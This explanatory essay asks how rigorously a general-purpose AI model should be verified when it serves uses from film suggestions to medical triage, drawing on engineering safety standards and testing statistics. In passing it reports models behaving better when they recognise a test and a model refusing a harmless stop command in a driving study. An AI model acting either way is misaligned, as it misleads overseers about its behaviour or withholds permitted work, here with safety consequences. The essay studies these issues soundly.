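# How much to verify a general AI model that serves both trivial and critical uses, and who should do it

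## Why a general model does not fit the usual rule of testing by consequence

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. European law calls it a general-purpose AI model. The best-known kind is the large language model, which today's chatbots run on. A few companies train foundation models, and many more build products on them. The consequences of failure vary widely between these products, so someone has to decide how much verification the model needs and who should do it. Verification here means all the testing and analysis meant to show that a model or product is safe enough for its use.

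Three companies could build different products on the same general model. A streaming service could use it to suggest films. A medical device manufacturer could put it in a triage tool that uses a patient's account of their symptoms to propose how soon a clinician should see them. A firm that sells control-room software could build it into an assistant for staff at a water treatment plant, who ask it what an alarm means or how far to turn down the chlorine.

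The company that trained the model is the *developer*. The streaming service, the device manufacturer and the software firm are *product builders*, which fit the model to a particular use by writing prompts, connecting tools, or fine-tuning (training the finished model further on a smaller dataset). The hospital and the water utility, which run the finished products, are *operators*. The streaming service runs its own product, so it is also an operator. Product builders and operators together are the *deployer side*.

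If the model gives a confident wrong answer, the film viewer has a dull evening. The same kind of error in the triage tool could leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room, and at the plant it could affect everyone who drinks the water. Severity, meaning how bad the harm is when someone acts on a single wrong output, depends on the product and its surroundings, so it can't be determined from the model alone.

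### How engineers tie rigour to consequence

Safety engineers have long had a rule for dividing up their effort: the worse a failure would be, the more rigorous the work to rule it out. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, turns the rule into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A SIL belongs to a safety function, such as a valve that closes by itself when the chlorine concentration runs too high. Each level has a band of tolerable failure rates for functions that rarely have to act, and another for functions that work constantly. The software company itemis gives these figures:

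| Level | Rarely needed function: chance of failing when needed | Constantly working function: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At the strict end of SIL 4, the hourly limit works out to about one dangerous failure in 114,000 years of operation.

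Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, describes a SIL as "a measure of required risk reduction, not a label", so engineers do not pick one to suit an industry or a type of equipment. Suppose, for example, that chlorine dosing goes wrong once in 10 years at one plant, and the utility will tolerate an actual overdose only once in 5,000 years. The shut-off valve may then fail at most one in 500 times it is needed, a probability of 0.002, which requires SIL 2. Now suppose a second plant also has a mechanical limiter that independently stops nine in ten overdoses. The valve is then needed only once in 100 years and may fail one time in 50, so SIL 1 is enough. The valve is the same in both plants, but the required SIL differs because it depends on the rest of the plant.

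The scale also has a lower limit. The process-industry standard BS EN 61511 does not apply below SIL 1, to functions that cut a risk by a factor of ten or less, according to *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The plant must still keep such functions in working order, but it does not have to meet the standard's more demanding requirements for them.

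The bands in the table cover random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, but not software faults, and this matters a good deal for AI. A software fault is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. itemis notes that nobody can meaningfully assess such faults as probabilities. For software, IEC 61508 therefore ties each SIL to a set of requirements on how people develop it, on the assumption that following them keeps faults out.

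Aviation drops the numbers for software almost entirely and counts objectives instead. DO-178C, the guidance that regulators accept for software on aircraft, has five levels, which depend on the worst thing the software could do to the aircraft. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists how many objectives the software must meet at each:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
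|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

An objective is a claim that the applicant has to back with evidence, for instance that the detailed requirements comply with the requirements for the whole system. The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C but hardly changes from B to A. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, Holloway and Graydon (2018) rewrote DO-178C as an explicit chain of argument and found that everything level A adds to level B concerns how confident one can be in the same conclusion. Part of that confidence comes from who does the checking. Some objectives require independence, which, as Ansys explains, means that the person who verifies an item must not be the person who produced it. IEC 61508 similarly requires assessors to be more independent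 as the risk grows, up to a separate organisation for the highest levels, according to a second article from Intertek (2026). So the older schemes already cover who should verify, as well as how much.

IEC 62304, the life-cycle standard for medical device software, also sorts software by the consequences of failure. As amended in 2015, it has three safety classes: class A for software that cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of harm, class B for software whose failure could cause a non-serious injury, and class C for software whose failure could cause serious injury or death. Manufacturers may take into account safeguards outside the software, so a triage tool might be in a lower class if a nurse re-checks every verdict than if it sends patients home unaided. Manufacturers must document an architecture for classes B and C, and a detailed design of each software unit only for class C.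 Class C applies until the manufacturer assigns a class.

### The step a developer cannot take

All three schemes start from a known use. The dosing example needed a rate of dangerous events, a tolerable rate of harm and a list of other protections, all of which are facts about a particular plant. Aviation depends on a known use just as strongly, though less obviously. Holloway and Graydon found that the whole argument of DO-178C rests on one claim, that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety, and that this claim refers to a description of the intended function outside DO-178C. The software's level also comes from outside the standard, from a separate safety assessment of the aircraft. If that assessment puts critical software at level D, dangerous errors are more likely to slip through, and if it puts trivial software at level A, the company wastes money.

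The developer of a foundation model lacks the input this first step needs. The film feature would sit at level E, with no objectives. The triage tool might well be class C, and the plant assistant would need an analysis of the plant. The same model weights would therefore need three different answers, and other companies will keep adding uses after release. Regulators take intended use to mean what the maker says a product is for, and the maker of a foundation model can at best say that it is for many things. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), a study of how people evaluate foundation models, also notes that a general model's contexts of use are harder to predict, which makes it harder to predict when the model can cause harm.

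In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argued that the risk of a general model is intractable to evaluate without a defined operating envelope, because there are too many applications and each brings its own risks. Khlaaf proposes adopting a practice from self-driving cars. Their makers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work properly, and a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather is not assumed to be safe on city streets in snow. Khlaaf would have people do the same for AI, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and points out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a generic vehicle.

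One obstacle to verifying a general model for the worst use anyone could put it to is that AI models typically aim for far less reliability than the most critical uses require. Such verification would cover the lesser uses too, since a model good enough for the water plant would surely be good enough for films. IEC 62304 takes a similar approach by default, treating software without a class as class C. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, compares the SIL 4 band with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The units differ, because accuracy counts errors per answer and the SIL band counts dangerous failures per hour. Still, a model that gave one answer an hour and got 99% of them right would err about once in 100 hours. If every error were dangerous, that would be at least a million times the rate SIL 4 allows. A model can be far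 more accurate than 99% on a narrow task, but then somebody has to name the task, and demonstrating such low failure rates by testing alone takes a very large number of trials.

The other trouble seems to me<br>

 the deeper one. The schemes work by checking software against requirements, and a foundation model has no list of requirements that covers triage, chlorine and films, so even unlimited effort would have nothing definite to aim at.

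### Parts made before anyone knows their use

Foundation models, like some older kinds of components, are sold before all their uses are known. A chip maker sells the same microcontroller for brakes and for seat heaters. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers this case with the concept of a *safety element out of context*, a part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into.

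Intertek (2026) describes how the supplier fills the gap with assumptions. Normally the carmaker analyses the vehicle's hazards and derives safety goals from them. Here the supplier assumes plausible hazards and safety goals, then chooses a target on the standard's scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). It designs and tests the part against that target as far as it can without a vehicle. The supplier records the results in a safety manual, which states what the part is guaranteed to do and what the carmaker must guarantee in return, such as timing limits or a backup mechanism elsewhere in the car. The carmaker is still responsible for testing the whole vehicle.

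The ASIL of such a part is only a target until the carmaker has integrated the part and confirmed the assumptions, so the common label "certified" overstates its status. If an assumption fails, so does the safety argument. According to Intertek, most integration problems come from violated assumptions that were already stated in the manual. The claim is plausible, though Intertek gives no figures and sells help with the problem.

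Aviation has a stricter arrangement for software, set out in *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. For each objective of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, the maker of a component states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about the user, what evidence it has, and what work remains. The integrator, the company that builds the component into an aircraft system, must confirm the assumptions and finish the remaining work, which typically includes timing and memory analysis, robustness testing, and testing the software with the hardware. An integrator that breaks an assumption, for example by switching compilers, loses the credit that depended on it.

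The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a component only after approving a real product that contains the component, and the letter must stress that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

Permission to reuse a software component can be narrow. DVSI's voice coder is a software module that digitises and compresses speech in an aircraft radio. Aviation Today (2005) reported that it was accepted as a level C reusable component after the radio was certified on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737-800. Anyone who moved the same software to different hardware would have to requalify part of it.

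### What carries over to a foundation model

The division of labour carries over to AI rather well. A developer could state what it tested, what it assumes about the product, and which problems remain open, and list the work left for the product builder. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* already makes a similar recommendation that developers document intended uses, limitations and ways to reduce risk, while the companies downstream still evaluate the risks of their specific uses. The aviation circular goes further by requiring the component's maker to keep a list of everyone who uses it and set up a way to share reports of problems in service, so that when one airline discovers a fault, the others can learn of it. This requirement would suit AI too, and it matters more when hundreds of applications may depend on a single model and fail together, as the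 Ada Lovelace Institute warns.

Some safety engineers already draw the boundary as aviation does. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in its setting, for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. RobotCorp assures the agent as configured for its own use, and the case relies on the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent without assuring it. Aviation integrators can also leave a component's inner workings to its maker, but they have the maker's evidence for each objective. A company that builds on a foundation model rarely has anything comparable.

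Part of the reason is access. The FAA circular entitles the integrator to the component's requirements and source code, or at least to an escrow arrangement, and the regulator can inspect all the data, even if it includes commercial secrets. By contrast, a carmaker that wants to use a language model has little access to the model's technical details and no control over its training data or training, according to *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover. Contracts or laws could change some of that, but they would not remove the more fundamental technical differences.

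A general model's inputs are open-ended. The maker of a voice coder can write down the permitted range of inputs because speech signals have known properties, but the triage tool receives whatever a patient types. A safety manual can require a supply voltage between two limits, and an engineer can measure it. No one has a comparable way to state, let alone check, that patients will describe their symptoms in ways the developer's tests covered.

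A general model also has no complete specification. Holloway and Graydon point out that under DO-178C, software that meets its requirements is safe only because a separate process is supposed to put everything safety needs into those requirements. This reasoning fails for a language model. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so careful engineering of the training code gives far less assurance about the finished model's behaviour than careful engineering gives for ordinary software. The product builder can and should write requirements for triage, but cannot trace them into the model as an aviation engineer traces a requirement into lines of code.

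A model may answer the same question differently each time, and small changes of wording can also change the answer, which the Ada Lovelace Institute lists among the reasons why evaluations are less robust than they look. Passing a test is therefore evidence of how the model tends to behave. By contrast, engineers can usually repeat a test of conventional software on fixed hardware and expect the same result.

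An experiment by Feakins and colleagues shows how these differences combine in a product. They took Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's spoken command into a program that moves the car, and ran it in a test environment with four models. Each model received 30 commands, ten each for motorway, junction and parking situations. Some models replied in under a tenth of a second, while some that do better on other tasks took many seconds, which is too slow for steering. One model refused an instruction to stop. The researchers attribute this to over-refusal, a tendency to decline harmless requests that results from the developer's training. Over-refusal is an annoyance in a chatbot but a hazard in a car, and it is hard to see how a developer with no car in mind would have graded it as a hazard.

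Thirty commands are too few to show how often such failures happen, and estimating that was not the study's aim. The study shows that testing in context can expose a danger that a general test would score as a minor fault. It also shows that the cause may lie in the model, where the carmaker can do little to fix it.

There are three views about who should do the verification. One is that product builders and operators should verify each product where it is used, as strictly as the possible harm from an error there requires. Another is that the developer should verify the model itself before anyone builds on it, because every product inherits the model's faults. The third is that the work should be divided according to the stakes. The developer would provide general evidence, and the builders and operators would run further tests that become stricter as the possible harm increases. Recent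 proposals in US medical regulation develop this third view.

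## How testing effort should rise with the harm at stake

Whoever does the testing has to decide how much more of it a triage tool deserves than a film feature. A natural starting point is expected harm, the average amount of harm a use would cause over some period, which is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = exposure × failure probability × severity

Exposure is the number of times the use occurs, and the failure probability is the chance that any one output is harmfully wrong. The figures in this example are fictitious:

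| Product | Answers a year | Chance that an answer is bad | Harm per bad answer | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film suggestions | 1 billion | 1% | $0.10 | $1 million |
| Triage | 1 million | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 million |

The triage tool gives a thousandth as many answers as the film feature, and its error rate is a tenth as high. Its expected harm is still 50 times as great, because each error does 500,000 times as much harm.

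Any comparison of harms needs a common scale, and money is the simplest, although putting a price on injuries is contentious. The totals also don't show who bears the harm. Ten million viewers lose ten cents each, while a thousand patients get dangerous advice.

### How many tests it takes to show a low failure rate

A builder can estimate exposure and severity by looking at the product and its surroundings. Estimating the probability of failure requires testing, and a small probability takes many tests to estimate.

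Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

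The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim only that the risk is probably below 3%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 tests without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score shows a failure rate below about 1 in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a perfect score 59% of the time.

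Engineers sometimes test on this scale. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, they ran the computer-based system that shuts down the reactor through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails in at most one emergency in 1,000 (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). For 99% confidence the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so the claim needed about 4,600 tests without a failure. If any test had failed, the engineers would have had to correct the software and start again.

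### Testing in proportion to harm

A builder can set the amount of testing by choosing a tolerable failure rate based on severity and then applying the rule of three. Suppose the builder accepts expected harm of at most 50 cents per answer. An error that costs $50 may then occur at most once in 100 answers, which takes about 300 tests without a failure to show. A triage error that costs $50,000 may occur at most once in 100,000 answers, which takes about 300,000 such tests. The number of tests needed therefore rises in proportion to the harm per error.

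In general, the number of tests needed is proportional to the severity of a failure. If s is the severity and c is the accepted harm per answer, the tolerable failure rate is c/s and the number of tests is 3s/c. If a bad film suggestion costs ten cents, the harm stays under the limit even if every suggestion is bad, so film suggestions need no safety tests, like aviation software at level E. If the builder limits a product's total harm instead of its harm per answer, the number of tests also depends on exposure, so doubling the number of patients doubles the tests needed.

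Higher stakes add far fewer tests when the failure rate to be ruled out stays the same. Kaur considers a regulator deciding whether a model fails once in 100 times or only once in 200, who initially thinks both equally likely. If releasing the worse model would do 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, 915 tests without a failure are enough to justify release. If it would do 10,000 times as much harm, the same formula requires about 1,830, only twice as many, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the harm ratio. Critical uses therefore need more testing mainly because they require lower failure rates, and only slightly because they require more confidence.

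### Spending until the last dollar stops paying

The proportional rule leaves out what testing costs and how much harm it prevents. In the example, the triage tool gives 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, which is 100 times the tolerable rate. A run of 300,000 tests would find about 300 dangerous answers, but patients would be no safer until someone acted on them.

An economist would instead keep spending on each product until another dollar of effort prevents only a dollar of harm. This is the rule of equal marginal returns. To apply it, one needs an assumption about how harm falls with effort. Let H be the expected harm that remains after one unit of effort, and suppose that e units reduce it to H/e^β, where β measures how quickly effort pays off. If each unit costs λ, the total cost of harm and effort together is

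H/e^β + λe

Calculus gives the effort that makes this total smallest:

e = (βH/λ)^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1, harm halves whenever effort doubles, and the best effort is the square root of H/λ. Fifty times the harm then justifies about seven times the effort, since the square root of 50 is 7.1. If a unit of effort costs $10,000 and the expected harms in the table are those after one unit, the two products compare as follows:

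| | Film suggestions | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort | 10 units | 71 units |
| Spending | $100,000 | $707,000 |
| Expected harm that remains | $100,000 | $707,000 |

If effort rose in proportion to harm, the triage tool would get 500 units instead of 71. The extra 429 units would cut dangerous answers from about 14 a year to 2, but they would cost about $4.3 million and prevent about $0.6 million of harm, so on these figures they would be a poor use of money. A patient who received one of the 12 avoidable answers might reasonably object, and a fixed limit on the failure rate protects patients regardless of cost. A regulator could use both rules, setting a maximum failure rate for every product and requiring further testing as long as it prevents more harm than it costs.

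The amount of effort justified also depends on β. If testing reduces risk more slowly, with β = 0.5, fifty times the harm justifies about 14 times the effort. If β = 2, it justifies less than four times the effort.

There is some reason to take β = 1 as a starting point, at least for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which testers ran a program until it failed, repaired the fault and ran it again. The program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on 0.08% after six. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend in which each repair cuts the failure rate by a factor of roughly four. Rarer failures take longer to find, so each repair takes about four times as much testing as the one before. The failure rate therefore falls roughly in inverse proportion to total testing, which is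 what β = 1 means.

All of this assumes that testing finds faults and that someone then fixes them. If nobody fixes them, testing prevents harm only when a bad result stops the release. Six repairs to one conventional program are weak evidence about AI, where faults are harder to fix. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but the builder of the triage tool would have to rewrite the prompt, add a filter, retrain the model or ask the developer to retrain it, and any of these changes may introduce new faults.

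### Effort on the shared model and on each product

The same formula shows how testing effort should differ between the model and a product. Finding and fixing a fault in the model benefits every product built on it, so the developer's H should be the expected harm summed over all uses, or at least the part that comes from faults in the model. Testing the triage product improves only that product, so H there is the product's own expected harm.

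Suppose one model serves the triage tool and 450 minor products, each with the same expected harm as the film feature. The expected harms total $500 million. With β = 1 and the same cost per unit of effort, the model justifies about 224 units of testing. The triage tool alone would justify 71 units, and each minor product alone would justify 10. Together, the minor products account for most of the case for testing the model, though none of them justifies much testing by itself.

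The developer's work on the model also reduces how much the builders need to do. If the developer halves the expected harm of every product, the best effort for each builder falls by about 30%. These effort levels would be best for everyone together, but a company that bears only part of the harm has reason to spend less.

A developer can't know the sum exactly, because builders will think of new uses after release, but a rough estimate is good enough. With β = 1, a developer that overestimates total harm by a factor of four puts in twice the ideal effort, and the total of effort and remaining harm is only 25% above the minimum.

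### What clean tests can't show

The rule of three is valid only under certain conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo list those that IEC 61508 sets, including that the tests contain the same mix of situations as real use, that the test runs are independent, and that the testers can detect any failure. A reactor protection system comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It normally restarts from the same state before each test, and the correct response to every simulated emergency is to shut the reactor down. All three conditions are hard to meet when testing a language model.

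If the mix of situations in the tests differs from the mix in real use, Bishop and Povyakalo multiply the upper bound on the failure rate by the largest ratio between any situation's share of real use and its share of the tests. In their example, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, but only six of those tests cover one rare situation. If that situation makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, the same tests support only about 1 in 25. Another 300 tests of that situation improve the figure to about 1 in 450.

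A developer's general tests can show much less about a critical product than about the model's overall use, because few of them cover what the product does. Suppose a developer runs 300,000 tests on a broad mix of questions without a failure, and one in 1,000 of the questions concerns triage. The tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 for that mix. But a triage tool receives only triage questions, so only 300 of the tests apply to it, and they support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100.

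Existing benchmarks also differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, by two measures of text similarity. Kaur notes that the benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, for which no large public collection exists.

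Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on past traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. OpenAI used this to forecast how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. Across several models, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though a few errors were about ten times larger. Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as tests almost every time but replayed conversations only 5.1% of the time, about the same as real traffic. But the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a new triage tool has no past conversations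 to replay.

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.1, Kaur calculates a divisor of 3.4, which makes 300 tests equivalent to about 88 independent ones. But asking each question only once can miss failures that appear when many users ask it. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates started near zero when testers sampled few answers per prompt, and levelled off only after a moderate number of repetitions.

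Correlated errors also make it less effective to have a second model check the first. If each model independently missed a dangerous case once in 1,000 times, both would miss it once in a million. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea in conventional software, where several teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable systems, testing can't easily show whether failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true rate could be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

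Someone has to judge whether each test answer is right. A clinician who spent five minutes on each of 300,000 triage answers would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Another AI model could check them faster, but it might miss some dangerous answers. If it detects only half of them, and finds none in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 6/n instead of 3/n. If it tends to fail on the same cases as the model under test, it may miss nearly all of the worst errors.

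Even if all the conditions hold, some failure rates are too low to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli considered a typical flight-control requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until the first expected failure would take about 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because under the trend they fitted, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 340,000 years.

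Their calculation is for systems that act about ten times a second. Testing takes much less time for a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If the system answers once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. An assistant that explains alarms at a water plant might be testable this way, if somebody can write enough realistic alarms and judge the answers.

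Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also argued that nobody could demonstrate the reliability that some critical software was supposed to have. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), they found that their basic message still held. Cheaper computing had made long test runs feasible, but the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the judging of results. They said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, because the reliability one can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They also did not think that good development practice, on which IEC 61508 relies for software, could make up for what could not be demonstrated. In 2011, the standard's users still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proved about a system's reliability.

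Researchers have since found ways to measure rare failures of language models with fewer tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sampling from the altered version, and reweighting the results to estimate how often the original would give such answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, given a specified mix of prompts. Such methods help only once someone has thought to look for a failure, and they don't show that the specified prompts resemble what patients will type.

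### Spending a hundred times more on the riskiest tasks

If harm is concentrated in a few uses, a company may be able to afford very expensive safety measures for them. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, which act through tools such as databases and web browsers. A safety tax is the extra cost of making an AI system safe, and the usual worry is that a company paying a large one will lose business to competitors that don't. Gooen points out that this assumes the company pays it on every action. If the company spends 100 times the normal amount on 0.1% of actions, its total costs rise by only about 10%.

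The extra money could pay for more checks while the agent works, or for a separate model that has been vetted much more thoroughly. Gooen thinks companies could get most of the available safety benefit by using such agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. Companies would have to learn to recognise these tasks, or arrange their work so that only a few processes can do great damage, just as they already give only a few employees access to the bank account.

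In the film and triage example, if one model serves both products, triage makes up 0.1% of the answers and 98% of the expected harm. With β = 1, a hundredfold increase in effort on triage would cut total expected harm from $51 million to $1.5 million, a reduction of 97%, and even a tenfold increase would cut it by 88%. Increases of this size are also reasonable under the rule of equal marginal returns, which gave the triage tool seven times the film feature's total effort. Because triage produces a thousandth as many answers, that is about 7,000 times as much effort per answer.

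The benefit shrinks if harm is less concentrated. If triage accounted for only half of the total harm, even a perfect triage tool would leave the other half. Gooen concedes that risk might be too widely spread for the approach to work, but doesn't expect this. The benefit also shrinks if harm falls slowly as testing effort rises. With β = 0.25, a hundredfold increase in effort cuts the harm from triage by a factor of only about three, and the total harm by 67%.

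Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that critical actions are rare. The company had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. Most were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Spending ten times as much on that 0.8% would raise total costs by about 7%, and spending 100 times as much would raise them by about 79%. On these figures, a tenfold increase looks affordable, but a hundredfold increase would need to be limited to a narrower group of actions.

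Irreversibility is an imperfect measure of how critical an action is, though. Anthropic's category of irreversible actions includes sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless, while an agent can do harm by misreading a patient's record without doing anything that looks irreversible. The data also count the actions that seem risky but don't measure their share of the total harm. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and Anthropic expects riskier uses to become more common. If critical actions grew to 5% of the total, even spending ten times as much on each would add 45% to costs.

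A reader of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked how the "top" tasks were ranked. Gooen answered with examples, such as work on a production database for nuclear weapons programmes, which suggests a ranking by how bad a failure would be. But under the rule of equal marginal returns, extra money should go where each dollar prevents the most harm, which may not be the most dangerous task. An extremely dangerous task may have faults that no affordable amount of testing would find. In that case, the money is probably better spent on a safeguard outside the model, like the mechanical limiter at the water plant.

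## The case for verifying at the point of use

A safeguard like the limiter at the water plant belongs to one product in one place, and a developer testing the model would not know about it. People who favor verification at the point of use argue from such cases that the harm an output does depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what checks. They conclude that only the finished product, in its setting, can be shown to be safe.

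In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this traditional approach of safety engineers "downstream" safety. "Upstream" work on frontier models looks for dangers that don't depend on an application, such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make bombs. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each use, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, insists on testing the finished device. Both approaches are downstream in this sense.

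Another argument for verifying at the point of use is that the product builder controls what a model can do there. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, gives the example of a model that writes a command to a database. The builder sets the permissions that determine whether the command runs, and decides what the system records and whether a person must approve an action first. The builder therefore often has the last chance to prevent harm. But the essay also assigns duties to model developers, because they control training, testing and release, so the principle, applied consistently, divides the work between developers and builders.

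### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningful only when they specify a context.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer that wanted to rule out phishing would have to make the model refuse to write emails. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, and a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. In each case the difference between good and bad use depends on facts the user can withhold, so making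 the model stricter to stop more criminals also turns away more honest users.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where the harm would occur, for instance in email scanners. They would keep red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but use it as early warning of what attackers can do. They would also have outsiders lead it. A developer has reason not to look for dangers, because if it finds one it can't fix, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a dangerous model.

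The argument works well for misuse but only partly for triage. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it applies less strongly to other failures. They exclude over-reliance on flawed medical advice from its scope, and add that studying models makes sense there. A patient with chest pain is not trying to deceive the triage tool, and advice to stay at home is wrong in any hospital, so a developer can look for that error without knowing the product. But the developer can't know how often patients will forget to mention the pain in their arm, or whether a nurse will catch the mistake.

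Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objecting to blanket statements on either side because some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its setting. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and they see some use in red teaming.

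### What benchmarks for alignment measure

A more general version of the argument comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is what the builder wraps around them (prompts, memory, tools, interface) and C is the setting, including the users and the oversight. Testing M alone can't reveal B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. Imagine two clinical products built on the same model. Asked about a drug interaction, one answers immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medications and allergies. Any test of the weights gives both products the same score.

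This is correct, but tests of the model are still informative. If a model has not learned that two drugs interact, asking about allergies won't help, and every product that relies on what the model has learned will have the same fault.

Vishwarupe and colleagues audited eleven alignment benchmarks to find out how much existing tests cover beyond the model itself. Alignment roughly means whether a model does what people want. They chose the benchmarks for influence and relevance, not for complete coverage. Five mainly score answer quality (TruthfulQA, IFEval, MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard). WildBench uses tasks from real chatbot conversations. Four others test interaction (CURATe, Rifts, τ-bench and Common Ground), and JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, served as a control.

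Two trained coders from outside the team scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features. These were whether it tests how well a system

- clarifies vague requests
- lets the user steer how it works
- helps the user check the answer
- keeps track of earlier turns
- builds a shared understanding
- shares the work of repairing misunderstandings
- adapts to the particular user
- operates within a realistic workflow with rules and oversight.

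The coders had to support every score above zero with evidence from the benchmark's documentation. They agreed on 81 of the 88 scores and settled the other seven by discussion, usually choosing the lower score. A senior adjudicator helped in two of those cases.

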